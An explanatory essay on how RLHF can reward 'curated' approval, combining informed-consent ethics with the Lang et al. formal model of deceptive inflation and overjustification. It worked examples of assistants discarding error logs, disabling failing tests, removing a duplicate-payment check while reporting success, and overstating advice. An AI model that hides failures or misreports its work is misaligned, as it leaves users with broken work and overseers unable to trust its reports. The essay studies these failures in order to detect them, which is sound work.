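# Informed and Curated Approval in Training AI from Human Feedback

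## How training turns approval into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its work. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Researchers applied the method to Atari games in 2017. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year, and it has been a standard part of building chatbots since. But people can only judge what they see, and when a model does much of its work out of sight, they often see only what it presents to them.

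Suppose a software assistant has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, the toolkit that lets programs compute on the card. The CUDA installation fails in two separate runs. In the first, the error message appears in the log. In the second, the assistant has added an instruction that discards error messages, so the log looks clean. A person who sees only the two logs prefers the clean one, and training on that preference makes the assistant more likely to discard error messages.

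The example comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024). They made it deliberately small, but they expect the same effect in larger systems with logs that run to thousands of lines. The preference for the clean log is an approval, which means any positive judgement that a developer uses for training, such as a high rating, a thumbs-up or a choice of one answer over another. The person who gives it is an evaluator, who may be a paid rater following instructions or a user of the finished product who clicks a button in passing.

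### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. So developers first train the model on example questions and answers (roughly 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe), which gets it to answer and stop.

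Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. Some developers also collect ratings on a scale. When several people judge the same output, someone has to decide how to combine their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this step as part of the method.

No developer can put a person behind every answer that a model produces in training, so the comparisons go into a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer changed to give a single number instead of text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fitted it on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Fitting it takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each answer has a value v, and the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference in value:

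P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

If the two values are equal, the evaluator picks A half the time. If A's value is higher by 2, the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Fitting the reward model infers scores from choices: if evaluators choose the clean log over the log with the error in 88 of 100 comparisons, the model ends up scoring the clean log about 2 points higher. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. The value v in this calculation is what the evaluator believes the work is worth, given what they saw. Lang and colleagues base their formal model of hidden information on this substitution of believed value for actual value.

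In the last step, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model strays too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only accurate on text that resembles what it learned from. With enough training, the language model produces odd text that scores higher than it should.

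The penalty limits that kind of failure. It does much less about the clean log, because the reward model correctly predicts that evaluators will approve of it. The evaluators were already mistaken about the installation, and a better reward model would reproduce the effect of that mistake more accurately.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. They rewrote the comparison formula in terms of the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers, so a developer can train the model directly on the choices. But the choices are the same, and Lang and colleagues show that their own results about hidden information also apply to this method.

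### What human ratings still do in 2026

RLHF used to make up nearly all of a model's training after its initial training on text. It is now one of several methods. Lambert describes three kinds of later training: training on worked examples, training on preferences (where RLHF dominates), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, shows how varied current training can be. For general tasks, the developers combine fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges. They also add answers by human experts as a guide to style, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic. For agent work, such as coding and search, they built more than 10,000 tasks with results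 that software can verify.

AI developers still use human judgement in training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company uses workers from data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026), in a summary of Gemini's training data, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, call the role of human feedback "central" even now that developers also train on synthetic data generated from written principles. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large that role is. These disclosures are only about a sentence long each, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises how little developers reveal about the process.

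Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not by itself solve the problem of the clean log, because a judge that reads only the log has no more information about the installation than a person reading the same log. An automatic check that tries to run CUDA gives more information, but someone has to be able to write it. For advice, explanation, tone and much of what people ask chatbots about, it is hard to say what such a check would test.

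### Informed and curated approval

An approval is informed if the evaluator would still give it after learning and understanding the facts that matter to the judgement. A rater who skims a correct proof and likes it has given informed approval if they would still like it after reading it carefully. The definition requires understanding because a rater can have the facts in front of them and still miss them. For example, a log may contain an error on line 4,000 that a rater with ten minutes will not find.

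An approval is curated if it depends on someone or something having selected or framed the information in a way that wins approval. The rater's preference for the run with the clean log is curated because it would go away if the rater were told that CUDA is missing.

Selecting evidence does not by itself make approval curated. Every summary leaves things out, but an evaluator who approves based on a summary has given informed approval if they would still approve after reading everything. Much approval is neither informed nor curated, such as when an evaluator approves by mistake, through haste or bad luck, and nobody has arranged the evidence. A developer would want to fix these mistakes too, though probably by different means.

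Bad luck and arrangement affect training quite differently, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model writes a program that passes six of its ten tests and fails four, and the evaluator has time to look at three of them.

If the three test results are chosen at random, the evaluator sees 60% passing on average. Single draws vary a lot, with one in six showing three passes and one in thirty showing three failures. But some draws make a program look better than it is and others make it look worse, so the errors largely cancel over many comparisons, and a program that passes seven tests will tend to beat one that passes six. If the model chooses the three results, all three pass every time. The evaluator has again seen three true results, but now thinks the program works.

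Three passes out of three would be decent evidence if the tests were drawn at random. A program that passes nine of the ten tests would produce that result 70% of the time, and one that passes only three would produce it less than 1% of the time. When the model chooses the tests, both programs always produce it, so the evaluator can safely conclude only that at least three tests pass.

Collecting more ratings does not help, because a thousand evaluators who each see three passing tests chosen by the model will agree and make the same error. Letting the model choose also changes what training rewards. When the tests are drawn at random, the model raises its average score by repairing the program. Learning to choose the tests raised the visible pass rate from 60% to 100% without any repairs, and once the model does this, increasing the number of passing tests from six to ten adds nothing to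 its score.

The randomness of the first draw matters, not just its small size. Suppose instead that the evaluator's screen never shows the security tests. Nobody has curated anything yet, but the errors no longer cancel, because they all concern the same part of the work. A model in training can then drift towards letting the security tests fail, since those failures don't lower its ratings. Its good ratings then depend on the evaluator not seeing those tests.

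### Four routes to curated approval

A model can win approval by hiding facts, selecting which true facts to show, raising expectations about outcomes, or changing what the evaluator prefers. Hiding is the easiest of the four to describe. In the case of the discarded error message, the evaluator had no access to a fact that mattered.

A misleading selection of true facts is harder to detect than a false statement. An auditor who checks the report on the ten tests line by line, however strictly, will find every line correct, because the problem is the seven results that the report omits.

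Raising expectations works because many ratings come in before anyone knows how things turned out. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to win back a customer, and one answer promises that a certain email will do it while another calls the email worth trying. The promise might well get the better rating that afternoon, and the training data would never show that the customer still hadn't replied a week later. Lang and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI that manages a person's assets assures them that the assets are growing when they are not. They leave such cases out of their mathematics, which assumes that what people see depends on the state of the world and never directly on what the AI tells them about it.

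Changing preferences differs from the other cases because the evaluator may have every fact right. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe falsely that the forest is degraded scrubland, which the truth would correct. Or the person might know that the forest matters ecologically but come under pressure, over the course of a conversation, to hold that economic needs should override its protection. Telling this person about endangered species would change nothing, because they already know. Approval of this sort can therefore pass the test for informed approval, unless the facts that matter include facts about the conversation and how it influenced the person.

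It is hard to say how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model explicitly intended to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In data from real users, conversations with that potential also received thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. These findings give some reason to think that training on approval would not reliably discourage the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about changed preferences in particular, because the measure groups values with beliefs and actions, and it records potential for distortion but usually cannot confirm that any occurred.

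None of the four routes requires a model that intends to deceive. Training tries out variations, scores them and makes the high scorers more common. This can produce an assistant that discards error messages but has no concept of an evaluator and no plan to fool one. In the simulations by Lang and colleagues, the assistant is a standard planning algorithm with a handful of possible actions, and the evaluator is a formula for a person's choices. Even this simple algorithm settles on hiding the error when the simulated person trusts silent logs too much. Lang and colleagues also cite a 2017 case, which nobody attributes to intentional deception, in which real evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

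Lang and colleagues therefore define a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive. Other researchers insist on intention, and some models may well meet that stricter standard. OpenAI's documentation for o1, which the same paper cites, describes the model sometimes giving information that it knew to be wrong. But even a developer who is convinced that a model means no harm still has to check whether its reports are true, for example whether CUDA is installed.

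## Decide what an approval has to show

When a user clicks "accept" on an assistant's installation of CUDA, the developer can treat the click as evidence that the user thought the work was good. The click may also authorise the assistant to carry on, for instance by restarting the computer. An approval can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly, so a developer has to decide what it is for before asking whether it is good enough.

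An approval is evidence of good work if people would be less likely to give it to bad work. It doesn't much matter how the developer got it. A user's continued use of a program after six months might be better evidence than any rating, though the user never meant it as a judgment. An approval can also authorise something, but only if a person with the right to decide the matter deliberately gives permission.

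Paid raters supply evidence but rarely authorise anything. A rater who picks the better of two answers about a stranger's tax return has no say over it. Users have authority over their own files, money and plans, so their clicks can commit them to an action. They also know things about their own aims that a rater can only guess, though the rater may have more time, written instructions and relevant training.

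### What it takes to authorise something

Most of the thinking about authorisation comes from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp argue in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) that a patient gives informed consent by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Going along with a proposal is not enough. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and a user who clicks "accept" because the assistant will not continue otherwise may not have given permission either. Someone who authorises something also takes on some responsibility for what follows.

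Hospitals also use "informed consent" for any consent that satisfies the rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is 19 and, after long thought, gives her twin sister a kidney in a state where people can't legally consent to surgery until 21. Carol authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The reverse happens when a patient signs a form without taking any of it in. A company's log of clicks on an "I agree" button can likewise show that the company followed its procedure without showing that anyone authorised anything.

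Of the three conditions, understanding matters just as much when approval is used as evidence, intention hardly matters, and control matters only if it distorts the verdict. A rater told what to compare and by what criteria is under a good deal of control but can still judge well. Flattery is more likely to distort the verdict, and telling people about an influence may not remove it. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) cite a social robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by matching its script to their cultural background. They doubt that even well-informed people can always resist such effects. They also think physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so this is probably less of a worry for chatbots.

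Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a waiver. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient can waive that duty for one operation. The waiver can never be fully specific, and they deny that more detail always makes it ethically better. It requires honest communication that the listener can follow. They object to picturing information as something that flows from one person to another, because this hides the act of communicating. An assistant can transfer all its information by attaching a 9,000-line log to its answer and still communicate very little.

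### The same approval, valid as consent and useless as evidence

*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) discusses only consent, but two of its cases also help distinguish consent from evidence. In both, a researcher is recruiting for the trial of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows about A and B, and nobody yet knows about C and D. She tells a volunteer about A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take part. In the second case, she also knows about C but withholds it. The volunteer hears the same words, understands them equally well and agrees.

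Bromwich and Millum judge the consent valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The volunteer's understanding is the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. They argue that the second consent is invalid because the researcher who hid risk C took control of the decision by choosing what the volunteer got to consider.

The two agreements are equally poor evidence that the drug is safe, though, because neither volunteer weighed risk C. Similarly, if an assistant honestly doesn't know that CUDA failed to install, the user's permission to continue may be valid, but their approval still rewards a broken installation.

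Bromwich and Millum call the withholding of risk C fraudulent disclosure, a term they use even when no one has bad intentions. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients after telling them only about a skin test for immunity. The researchers believed that the cells were harmless and that the word "cancer" would cause needless alarm. But if they expected the word to put patients off, they had good reason to think it mattered to the patients' decision.

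That suits the case of AI, where training can produce misleading reports without any plan to mislead. The requirement that the discloser know the fact is harder to apply. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) say that a researcher must disclose something if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. People disagree about whether a language model knows what is in its own log, but an auditor can avoid this dispute by checking whether the fact was in the model's context. Bromwich and Millum also count it as control when a researcher chooses not to find out something she suspects is relevant, which would cover an assistant that has learned to skip the tests it is likely to fail.

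Millum and Bromwich's most contested claim is that people can give valid consent without understanding everything that others ought to tell them. They cite a survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that their treatment had been proven the best for their cancer and another 40% were unsure. 64% failed to recognise that the trial carried extra risks. If consent required understanding all of that, a great deal of medical research would be going ahead without valid consent. So they ask only that people understand that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be agreeing to. In one of their examples, a woman called Dawn may well give valid consent even though she gets bored with a clear consent form after two minutes, goes back to the television and signs anyway.

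Many bioethicists reject this, arguing that disclosure would be pointless if nobody had to understand it. A developer who wants evidence can side with them without settling the argument about consent, because an error message that a rater never took in cannot have affected the rating.

### Deal-breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that deception cancels consent whenever it hides a deal-breaker, meaning a feature that would make the person unwilling, all things considered. For example, someone agrees to have their hair dyed chestnut, but the dye is pink. Or someone who loathes Chihuahuas hands over a key after being told that the visiting dog, a Chihuahua, is a Great Dane. It doesn't matter whether other people find the objection silly. Dougherty's broader account is that a person consents to what happens only if they would still go along with it knowing its features.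 This is very close to the definition of informed approval. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, prefer to say that the deceived person gives valid consent, but to something other than what happened. In their terms, the rater who liked the clean log was right to approve of a successful installation, but no successful installation took place.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) think that Dougherty's account invalidates too much consent. In Dougherty's own example, Candace stores some antique skis in Courtney's basement with Courtney's permission. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused had she known. On Dougherty's account, Courtney did not consent, although Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum object that people would then have to search for each other's possible deal-breakers, and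 that many choices people merely regret would count as violations of their rights.

Both objections lose their force when approval is treated as evidence. Courtney's agreement does not show that she would be content to have those skis in her basement, and we can say so without accusing anyone. A user who regrets accepting a program because it lost records has learned something about the program. Bromwich and Millum also object that a later change of heart could make bad consent good. This objection still applies, since a person may come to approve because their tastes have changed rather than because they know more.

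Another problem, which they mention only in a footnote, matters more for anyone running a feedback process. A woman might say yes to a man, change her answer to no if she learned about his taste in television, and change it back to yes if she also learned that he stands up to bullies. An auditor who reveals a single damaging fact could get almost any piece of work rejected in the same way, and would be curating disapproval. The auditor has to present the facts together, including those that favour the work.

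### Which facts are material

Nobody can disclose everything, so doctors need a rule for deciding which facts to disclose. *Canterbury v Spence*, a 1972 US appeals court decision, set an influential one. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would be likely to attach significance to it. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so a tiny chance of death may be material. A doctor need not mention dangers that everybody knows about, such as infection after surgery. Many courts had let the profession's customs determine what patients should be told, but the judges rejected this approach because a patient's right to decide would then extend only as far as doctors chose to let it. They also refused to require "full" disclosure, which they thought unrealistic.

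In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must also consider which risks the particular patient would find significant. An expectant mother faced a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth, which then occurred. According to the Legal Action Group's summary of the case, her doctor did not tell her about the risk because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor believed was not in their interests. This is an especially clear case of curated approval, since the doctor withheld the risk because of what patients chose when they knew about it.

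Under the test that the UK Supreme Court endorsed, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would be likely to care about it. The judges took the test from an Australian case in which a woman who was already blind in one eye lost the sight of the other after surgery. The risk meant far more to her than to most people. The judges also rejected the idea that a doctor may stay silent until the patient asks, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask the right question. Raters have the same problem, since one who has never heard of discarded error messages won't ask to see them.

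Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024), a law firm's guide, quotes the US Supreme Court's rule on what companies must tell shareholders before a vote. Under that rule, an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, even if it would not have changed the vote. So an auditor can list the material facts first, then find out whether they change anyone's approval.

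It is hard to find out whether someone would have decided differently if they had known the material facts. In *Canterbury v Spence*, a patient could win only if disclosure would have led them to refuse treatment. The judges thought the patient's own answer would be a guess, coloured by the injury that had since happened, so they asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. Under that test, a patient with unusual but sincere reasons for refusing may lose. A developer has a better option than a court, because it can show the material facts to fresh evaluators before they decide.

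### What a fully informed person would want

The courts ask what reasonable people would decide if they had some extra facts. Several philosophers go much further and define a person's good as what that person would want if they had all the relevant facts. If they are right, a user's informed approval of advice is about the best possible evidence that the advice is good for that user.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant available information, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, with full information and unlimited powers of reasoning, who would want the first to drink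 clear fluids. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good is what this better-informed version would want him to seek in his actual situation.

J. David Velleman replied to Brandt in 1988 that facts have no neutral presentation. The same facts can be presented in words or in pictures, and the choice may affect what people want. Asking for a vivid presentation doesn't settle which one to use, so there may be no such thing as what a person would want given the facts. A developer faces a small version of this problem whenever an assistant can report either a 3% failure rate or a 97% success rate. One answer is to try several fair presentations. If the preference stays the same across them, nobody has to identify the neutral one. If it changes, Velleman's objection stands for that case, and someone also has to decide which presentations were fair.

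David Sobel (1994) raised a problem with judging between two ways of living. One might have to know each from experience, but part of what it is like to lead an Amish life may be ignorance of the alternatives, and a judge who has tried them all can no longer have that experience. Connie Rosati (1995) added that gaining all this knowledge might change someone so much that it is unclear why her preferences should have authority over the original person.

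Railton's version partly answers Rosati, because the informed Lonnie says what he wants for the ordinary Lonnie and not for himself, though one can fairly ask whether he would still care about the right things. Sobel himself later defended idealised preferences, arguing in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that extra information helps to show whether a person favours an option as it really is or only as they imagine it. This more modest aim is enough for most feedback. A user who learns that a report left out a failed test is still recognisably the same user. The objections still largely apply to advice about, say, whether to have a child.

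Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the 2017 work on Atari games, proposed something similar for AI in *Approval-Directed Agents* (2014). His agent would always take the action that its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. The overseer would rarely have to deliberate, because the agent would predict the rating. To make such judgements practical and reliable, Christiano suggested starting with simple agents and using them to help the overseer judge more capable ones.

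In practice, RLHF replaces the long reflection with whatever time a rater has. Even the original proposal mainly gives the overseer more time rather than more information. Someone who spends an hour alone with the clean CUDA log might become suspicious enough to run a test, or might just become more confident.

### The survival test

Given these arguments, approval is informed if the evaluator would still give it after taking in all the material facts together. Material facts are those that a reasonable person in the evaluator's position would probably give weight to, plus any that this evaluator is known to care about.

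To apply the test, an auditor writes the list of facts before looking at the ratings, so that the ratings can't influence the list. The list includes facts in the work's favour. The model whose work is under review shouldn't write it. The auditor puts the facts in terms the evaluator can follow, checks that the evaluator has understood them, and tries a second wording if the first might be influencing the answer.

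Comparing two groups avoids asking anyone what they would have thought. Suppose 80 out of 100 evaluators approve of a report by itself. Another 100, chosen at random from the same pool, see the report together with the material facts, and 30 approve. If the groups are alike, at least 50 of the 80 who approved would not have done so if they had seen the facts. The number could be as high as 70, if the facts would have led all 20 of the others to approve.

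An approval that passes the test does not depend on ignorance of the listed facts. The work may still be wrong, because a rater can understand every listed fact and misjudge a proof. Failing the test doesn't prove curation, since the volunteer whose researcher had never heard of risk C would also fail.

#### A coding report

A user asks an assistant to speed up a program that loads each day's payments into a database. The assistant reports that loading now takes four minutes instead of twenty and that all tests pass. The user approves. The full record shows that the assistant renamed some variables, switched off two failing tests and removed a check for duplicate payments. It also shows that both tests were already failing before the assistant started and cover a feature the company has dropped.

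The switched-off tests and their history are material, but the new variable names are not. A user who heard only that the assistant had switched off two failing tests might well withdraw the approval, and might restore it after hearing the tests' history. The missing check means that customers could now pay twice. Few users would accept the faster program if they knew that, so the approval fails.

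The developer should therefore not train on the approval as evidence of a good change. It is also doubtful as an authorisation, since the removal of the check was in the assistant's own record and any user would expect to hear about it. Suppose instead that the assistant had kept the check and the duplicates came from an undiscovered bug in a widely used library. The user would then have authorised the change, but the approval would still be bad evidence that the change was good.

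#### A piece of personal advice

A woman asks an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned that her father is ill and that she visits him every weekend. The assistant recommends the job, focusing on the salary and career prospects, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

If rents in the new city would use up most of the pay rise, that is material for almost anyone. The two-hour journey each way to her father is material because of what she has said. A paid rater who saw only the final answer would have no reason to think of the journey, and might give the same approval with less basis for confidence.

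The wording matters more here than it did for the program. She could hear that she would spend four hours on the train each weekend, or about 200 hours a year. If she approves of the advice either way, her approval is fairly solid. If her approval depends on the wording, the developer would do better to leave the rating out than to pick the version that gives the preferred result.

She can't learn from any disclosure what living in the new city will feel like. If she still approves of the advice after disclosure, her approval shows that the advice fits what she cares about, given what anyone could have told her at the time. It doesn't show that the move will go well or that the conversation didn't change her priorities. Her approval of the advice also doesn't authorise the assistant to accept the job for her.

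### Where the comparison with consent fails

Trust can be enough for valid consent, but it makes approval weaker evidence about the work. Bromwich and Millum describe Gabriel, an experienced research volunteer who skims a consent form and tells his doctor that he trusts her judgement more than his own. If she is willing to explain everything and he declines the explanation, his consent may be valid. A user can likewise trust an assistant with a decision, but a developer who trains on that user's approval learns that the user trusts the assistant, and very little about the work.

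A developer can also average ratings as evidence of which answers people like, but cannot treat the average as consent to act for a user who objects. If nine raters find an explanation clear, a tenth probably will too, but nine patients who agree to an operation have not agreed on behalf of a tenth.

Training also goes beyond the limits of ordinary consent. Writing about personal data, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people normally consent to something for a particular purpose, with some idea of the outcome and the option of withdrawing. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks may find that a model trained on the recordings can make the same voice endorse a politician, and removing their influence from the model is very hard. Similarly, a thumbs-up for one answer affects the answers that strangers get, though the person who gave it had no authority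 over what those strangers see.

When an omission wins approval, training also spreads it to every user the model talks to, so it can be worth keeping out of the training data even if it is too small to invalidate one person's consent.

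## Work out what the evaluator cannot see

To apply the survival test, an auditor has to know which facts the evaluator missed. For the clean CUDA log, the only such fact is the failed installation. A developer can use the formal model of Lang and colleagues to calculate how much an evaluator who misses such facts overestimates a piece of work, and to predict what an AI will learn from ratings that contain this error.

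### True and apparent returns

In the model, a task is a sequence of states. A state covers everything relevant at one moment, such as which packages are on the computer and whether an installation has just failed. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how much the evaluator would like or dislike it. The true return G of a sequence is the sum of its states' rewards.

The evaluator sees observations instead of states. An observation function O assigns each state an observation, such as a log entry, and several states can share the same observation. For example, the log gets no new entry if nobody has tried to install CUDA, or if the installation failed and the assistant discarded the error message.

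From the observations, the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have happened. The apparent return is the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is what happened, O(s) is what the evaluator saw of it, and the sum runs over every sequence s′. Suppose the evaluator sees a quiet log and considers two outcomes equally likely, one worth 1 and the other worth −5. The apparent return is then −2, whichever outcome occurred.

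The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. The evaluator is otherwise close to ideal, with fixed values and a full understanding of whatever is on the screen. When comparing two pieces of work, the evaluator follows the logistic formula that reward modeling assumes, applied to apparent returns. Lang and colleagues know that real people don't behave like this, but they chose generous assumptions so that any failure in the model would come only from the missing information.

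### Why training raises the apparent return

If evaluators saw everything, a learner with enough comparisons could calculate the true return of every sequence, up to a constant that does not affect which behaviour is best.

When evaluators see only part of what happened, the same calculation recovers the apparent returns, G_obs, because those are what people compared. Ordinary RLHF doesn't model evaluators' beliefs and treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened. So with unlimited data, the reward model converges on G_obs. Training then looks for the policy (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, but the developer wants the policy with the highest average true return, J.

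The argument needs observations to be deterministic, so that a given state always produces the same observation. It also needs a reward model that can score a whole sequence at once rather than adding up separate scores for each state. Chatbot reward models meet this second requirement because they score whole answers.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can go wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each sequence:

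E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any sequence, at most one of the overestimation error and the underestimation error is above zero. Averaged over the sequences a policy produces, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals J_obs − J, the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is.

They define both failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which in their results is the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, meaning that the AI looks better by misleading the evaluator. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower, meaning that the AI corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work but makes the work worse in doing so.

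"Informed and Curated Approval in Training AI from Human Feedback" illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the advisor learns more about how hard the student has been working, but the two never discuss what to do next.

The choice of reference policy matters. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons told Filan that the team had worried about an AI that could read someone the phone book but doesn't. The listener ends up knowing less than they might have, but few people would call the AI deceptive. Measuring errors in returns excludes facts nobody cares about, and comparing with the best policy means the AI only has to be as informative as it would be if it did the job well. A policy can therefore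 leave the evaluator with too high an opinion of the AI's performance and still not count as deceptive, if the best policy would do the same.

Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to training. If observations are deterministic, a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs.

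The proof compares the policy that training selects with the best policy. The selected policy looks better but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the selected policy must have higher overestimation error, lower underestimation error, or both. If its overestimation error is higher, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which also requires that it look better. Lower underestimation error makes it a case of overjustification, because it is also worse.

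Ordinary RLHF can find the best policy if that policy also looks best to evaluators, even when they misjudge the work, so the theorem does not predict that training will go wrong. In one of the paper's small examples, the AI takes the best available action, but the evaluator mistakes it for something better and overrates it. An auditor who finds that raters overestimate the work has therefore found a risk, but still has to check whether some worse behaviour would look better to them.

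### How much suspicion stops the hiding of errors

The CUDA example shows how to answer that question with numbers. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA after that adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. If the assistant has discarded the error message, the failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much more the evaluator dislikes a concealed failure than an open one.

After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, try CUDA with errors logged, or try it with errors discarded. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant either stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The apparent return for this log is then 1 − h(5 + r). With r = 1 and h = 50%, the possible outcomes are as follows.

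| What happened after the driver | What the log contains | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes, but its log looks like −2 to the evaluator, while the log of a failure with visible errors looks like −4. Discarding errors therefore raises the rating only when the installation fails, because the success message appears either way when CUDA installs.

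A failure in plain view costs 5 points for certain. A quiet log costs h(5 + r) points, because the evaluator only suspects the failure. So hiding pays as long as h(5 + r) is less than 5, or

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so training will still teach the assistant to discard errors even if the evaluator thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the quiet log conceals a failure. If the evaluator dislikes concealment more, so that r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with different values of h and r, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

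The threshold is the penalty for an open failure divided by the penalty for a hidden one, which suggests that developers could lower it by asking raters to be more lenient about failures that the AI admits. If raters took off only 2 points for an open failure and still took off 6 for a hidden one, the threshold would drop from 83% to 33%. But this leniency would also make trying CUDA appear worthwhile once the chance of success passed one in six, when it is really worthwhile only above one in three.

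More suspicion does not always help either. The next table shows the average returns of the three policies, again with r = 1, when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and when it has a 10% chance.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after the driver | True average | Apparent average, 50% suspicion | Apparent average, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
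| 50% | Try, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, errors discarded | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When an attempt has an even chance of success, raising the evaluator's suspicion from 50% to 90% fixes the problem, and training picks the honest attempt. When the chance is one in ten, the assistant should stop, but an evaluator with 50% suspicion teaches it to try anyway and hide any failure. An evaluator with 90% suspicion teaches it to try openly and fail nine times out of ten, because stopping looks too much like a cover-up. This is overjustification, in which the assistant accepts visible failures to show that it isn't hiding any.

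No amount of suspicion from the evaluator would get the AI to stop. A hidden attempt produces either a visible success or the same quiet log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping, however unlikely success is and however much the evaluator hates concealment. When the chance of success is below one in three, ordinary RLHF cannot find the right behaviour in this example.

### The cost of proving that work was done

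In a companion example, an assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installer logs only errors by default, so a successful installation is silent. The assistant can turn on verbose logging to prove that it succeeded, but the evaluator would rather not read the output. From the point where Python is installed, the assistant earns 5 points for a silent success, 4 for a verbose one, and −1 for a failure.

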